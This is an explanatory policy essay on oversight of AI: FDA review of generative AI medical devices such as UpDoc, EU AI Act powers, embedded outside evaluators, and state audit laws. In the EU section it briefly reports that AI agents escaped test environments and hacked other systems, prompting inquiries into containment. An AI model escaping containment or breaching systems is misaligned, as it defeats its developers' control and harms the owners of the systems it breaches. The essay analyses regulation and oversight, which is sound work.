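Responsibility is hard to divide even with good experiments. Suppose that removing the bank's lending policy alone would cut the bakery's refusals by 30 percentage points, removing the vendor's loan files alone would cut them by 40, and removing both would cut them by 60. The separate effects add up to 70 points, 10 more than the joint effect. The Shapley rule would assign 35 of the 60 points to the files and 25 to the policy. A court would still have to decide who should have known better, given that neither the vendor nor the bank had seen the other's material.

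### UpDoc and the count of generative AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long approved software for stated uses. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology, and most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This route suits task-specific tools because the FDA can compare, for example, a program that measures tumours with an older one that does the same.

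Sources disagree about whether any of these devices uses generative AI. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that on 25 June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what the company describes as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, which may have been out of date. In September, however, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and still no generative one.

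The two claims probably describe different parts of the same product, UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says the software computes insulin instructions from treatment parameters set by a clinician. Patients can report their blood glucose by voice or text. The product includes a "Conversation Service", but the summary doesn't mention a language model. The FDA's public database lists UpDoc, cleared on 23 December 2025, as a drug dose calculator. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a language model that handles the conversation and a locked algorithm that sets the dose.

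The FDA did clear a product that contains a language model, but it seems to have cleared the product as a calculator. It presumably doesn't count the product as a generative AI device because the dose calculation isn't generative. This is an inference from the documents, in which the FDA doesn't explain its count. Some of the confusion may also come from the "breakthrough" status the agency has given several generative tools, which doesn't authorise their sale.

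UpDoc's design resembles the restricted version of the lending assistant, where ordinary software limits what the language model can do. An auditor can test the dose calculation much as they would test a credit-scoring model, but the conversation is harder to check. Under a hypothetical rule, the software adds 2 units of insulin when the average of three morning readings is above 130. A patient reports 128, 118 and 126, which average 124, so the dose should stay the same. If the language model records 118 as 180, the average becomes about 145, and the software raises the dose even though its algorithm is correct.

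Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) similarly says that the main risk in such a design is that the model fails to extract and pass on the right facts. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, also notes that the public record doesn't identify the model, its version, its prompts or its sampling settings. UpDoc submitted no clinical study for the clearance. The FDA relied on software documentation and on tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

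The FDA also authorised UpDoc's predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes the company may make without a new submission and how it will test them. UpDoc can add languages, new insulin products and other ways of entering data. Every change has to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. The published categories don't include replacing or updating the language model. A hospital can't tell from the summary which model its patients are talking to, or whether the company would have to report a change.

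### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on devices in which generative AI does more of the medical work. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance. It proposes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

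The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation doesn't lower the risk.

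The device maker would have to evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, and "not the foundation model standing alone". It would first run many tests, for example of whether the product recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose and answers reworded questions consistently. Depending on the risk, the maker might then try the device on past cases, run it beside normal care with its outputs hidden, or conduct a clinical trial. The FDA calls this a competency-based approach and compares it with how medicine assesses doctors, who also can't be examined on every situation they will meet.

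Testing the whole configuration answers one of the main objections to audits of general-purpose models. The comparison with doctors is weaker, because a doctor who passes a cardiology exam has also had years of supervised practice, while a model can score well on exam questions and then fail when someone rewords them. The FDA's proposed tests include rewording, though, and the stage with real cases should catch some of the other failures.

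The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. By the rule of three, a device that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail in 0.3% of cases. At that rate, if 100,000 patients used it each month, about 300 would receive a bad answer. A clinician who reviewed 1,000 random answers in the first month would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but by then most of those 300 patients would already have received their bad answer.

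Requiring less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards may be acceptable for advice about a rash but not about insulin. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a model, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It also has a commercial interest, because lighter requirements before launch would help its clients. The FDA is trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts some companies from prior authorisation while they collect data on real use. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

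Like the bank, device makers must handle updates to a model they don't control. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such a model can affect what the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. The FDA asks how makers should detect these changes, and Covington lists contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do so.

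Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a performance test every night. This test would need an even stricter threshold than the bank's monthly one to avoid frequent false alarms. A contract requiring the developer to tell the maker what had changed would be cheaper, but it would work only if the developer noticed the change. The nightly test can also catch accidental changes that the developer misses. A maker that detects a change would probably have to repeat its original tests on the new version. It may be unable to return to the old version unless the contract guarantees that option.

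### What a master file would contain

A device maker can't describe a model's training if the developer won't disclose it. The FDA has therefore suggested that developers could voluntarily submit a confidential "master file" on a general-purpose model. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application, with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this with drug regulation, where a gel capsule maker can show the FDA its recipe without showing it to the drug company that buys the capsules.

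Innolitics lists the contents that the FDA has in mind. The right-hand column sets out the limits of each item as evidence.

| In the master file | What it would not prove |
|---|---|
| The model's architecture | How the model behaves inside a particular device |
| Where the training data came from | That the list is complete, or that any source caused a given answer |
| Known failures in healthcare | That there are no others |
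| Test results for different groups of people | That the results still hold after the device maker's prompts and fine-tuning |
| Safeguards against harmful outputs | That they are switched on in the version the device uses |
| Commitments to give notice of updates | That the developer keeps them |
| Whether audit logs are available | That the logs are accurate |

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a master file would not authorise the model for use in any device, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The file would be the developer's own account of its model. To rely on it, the FDA would at least need to know that it describes the version used in the device. A signed hash of the weights could link the file to a specific version, and an attestation from secure hardware could show that the device runs those weights.

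Confidentiality makes developers more willing to take part, but it also limits who sees the information. The FDA's reviewers could read about a known failure with children's doses while the device maker and the hospital did not know about it. The FDA could presumably ask the device maker to test children's doses without revealing why.

The FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a good file could help a developer win medical customers. That is plausible for developers that want to sell to hospitals, but medicine may be too small a part of the market to matter much to the largest developers. If the files stay voluntary, the developers with the fewest problems to disclose will probably give the FDA the most complete files.

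### The comments filed by October

*GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This doesn't settle which company should be responsible, since a device maker may know little about the model inside its product.

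The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes broad claims of "competency". The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, wants the FDA to test whether a device can do defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to record where it is unreliable. It also worries that sharp lines between risk categories would lead companies to design products around those lines instead of the risks. Testing by task would give the FDA clearer evidence for deciding on a stated use. But patients can take a long conversation well outside that use, so the FDA would still need tests of whether the product stays within it.

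ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, also wants the FDA to regulate by clinical function and risk instead of by technology. It argues that the agency should compare a device with the care patients would otherwise receive (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In some rural areas, the alternative is a wait of several months or no care at all.

This is a fair point about approval, because a device that is worse than a good doctor may still help patients who have no doctor. The same test results could then justify approval in one place and refusal in another. A regulator that used this standard would need evidence about both local care and the device, and would have to prevent the device from being used in places with better alternatives.

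### What the EU can demand

The European Union regulates general-purpose models as well as the products built on them. Its AI Act requires a developer to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and how the developer checked it for biases. This is much more detail than the Act requires in the public summary of training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

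The Act entitles companies that build on a model to less information. A developer has to tell them what the model can and can't do, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data, but it can protect its trade secrets. The developer owes this information to the lending assistant's vendor, which built the assistant on the model. The bank only uses the assistant, so it has to get the information from the vendor.

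A company that modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that can't find out the original figure should instead use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk.

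Fine-tuning rarely comes near these thresholds. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the vendor would use 6 × 70 billion × 20 million, or 8.4 × 10¹⁸, operations to train a model with 70 billion weights on 5,000 loan files of 4,000 tokens each. The lower threshold is about 4,000 times as high. The vendor would therefore have none of a model developer's duties, even though its files caused most of the postcode's effect. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's treatment of a particular group.

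The vendor would still have duties as the seller of a finished system. The Act treats software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and this could cover a credit application from a bakery owner who trades as an individual. However, an amendment has postponed those duties until December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if they aren't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model through an API or with access to source code, or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets a national authority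 ask the AI Office to obtain information about a high-risk system's underlying model if the authority can't finish investigating the system without it, which would be very useful to a bank supervisor.

The Commission's first reported inquiries under these powers concern security. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, which would let the Commission inspect a model on sale but not the experiments that revealed its faults.

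### Outside evaluators and state audit laws

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without a legal order. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

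OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners bank supervisors station inside large banks. The evaluators may well see as much as bank examiners do, but the law gives examiners their access, and the bank can't end it. Examiners can also report secrets to a supervisor with the power to act on them. METR has no such power, and a redaction could remove the detail a regulator needs. Delays also matter because models change so often. If the evaluators had found a fault in the March model and published in July, the bank using the model would have learned about the fault after the developer had replaced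 it.

These evaluators mostly study dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour, so they may never look at small-business lending. But someone with an employee's access could check claims that the bank's regulator can't, such as whether a list of training sources is complete. A regulator could ask for such checks as part of a developer's next agreement.

Three US states took steps towards third-party audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for AI legislation and advised lawmakers on some of these measures.

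| State | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have independent audits every year, with rules on access, retention and publication |
| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an audit |
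| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a state commission study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation |

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires developers to undergo an audit. Its law focuses on catastrophic risks and whether developers follow their published safety plans, so it wouldn't cover the lending assistant's vendor. The audit could still give regulators a verified account of how the developer controls its model versions.

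The Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which can be ruined if they approve false accounts, as Arthur Andersen was after Enron collapsed. But accountants check a company's books against detailed standards. The only widely recognised framework for AI risk in the United States is NIST's, which is voluntary. California is therefore right to work on standards alongside its register, because registering auditors doesn't establish what they should check.

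### Whether to regulate models or their uses

The FDA's paper says the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such" but regulates medical devices. Wang, Selbst and colleagues also want regulators to focus on uses, which lets them define the task, the people affected and an acceptable error rate.

In *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, argues that the governance of AI models should focus on actionable outcomes instead of interpretability. He compares language models with value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on its investments. When a value-at-risk model's predictions are wrong, risk managers can trace the fault to a component, such as an out-of-date series of prices, and replace it, but nobody can do this with a language model.

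Hsu's approach would suit the bakery. The owner needs a fair decision soon, and the bank can remove the postcode from applications long before anyone knows which training text led the model to associate the district with bad debts. But the assistant could still recognise the district from a street name in the business plan, and another bank that uses the same developer's model would have to discover the fault for itself.

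The main argument for regulating models directly is that a flaw many products inherit from the same model can be too small for any one company to notice. Suppose 200 medical products use the same model, and an update raises their rate of serious errors from 1% to 1.5%. A company that reviews 1,000 of its product's outputs should expect to find 15 errors instead of 10. Even at the old rate, it would find 15 or more about 8% of the time, so it might reasonably do nothing. If reviewers checked 1,000 outputs from each of the 200 products, they would find about 3,000 errors where they expected 2,000, a difference that chance couldn't plausibly explain.

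Only someone who knows that the products share a model can combine the figures. Often only the developer can correct the fault. Each of the 200 makers could add its own filter, but the filters would differ in quality, and some makers wouldn't add one.

Most of the postcode's effect came from the vendor, so regulating the developer wouldn't have prevented it. Correcting the model upstream also changes every product built on it, including those that worked well. For the other 199 device makers, the correction is the kind of third-party update that the FDA wants them to detect. The developer would have to give these device makers notice and keep the old version available while they repeat their tests.

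The case for approving and correcting particular uses is stronger, because the evidence for those decisions exists and a regulator can already get most of it. But a regulator that deals only with uses will keep finding the same faults one product at a time. It could reduce this repetition without certifying whole models by requiring every report of a serious error to name the exact model version. Most deployers can't name the version today unless their suppliers tell them.
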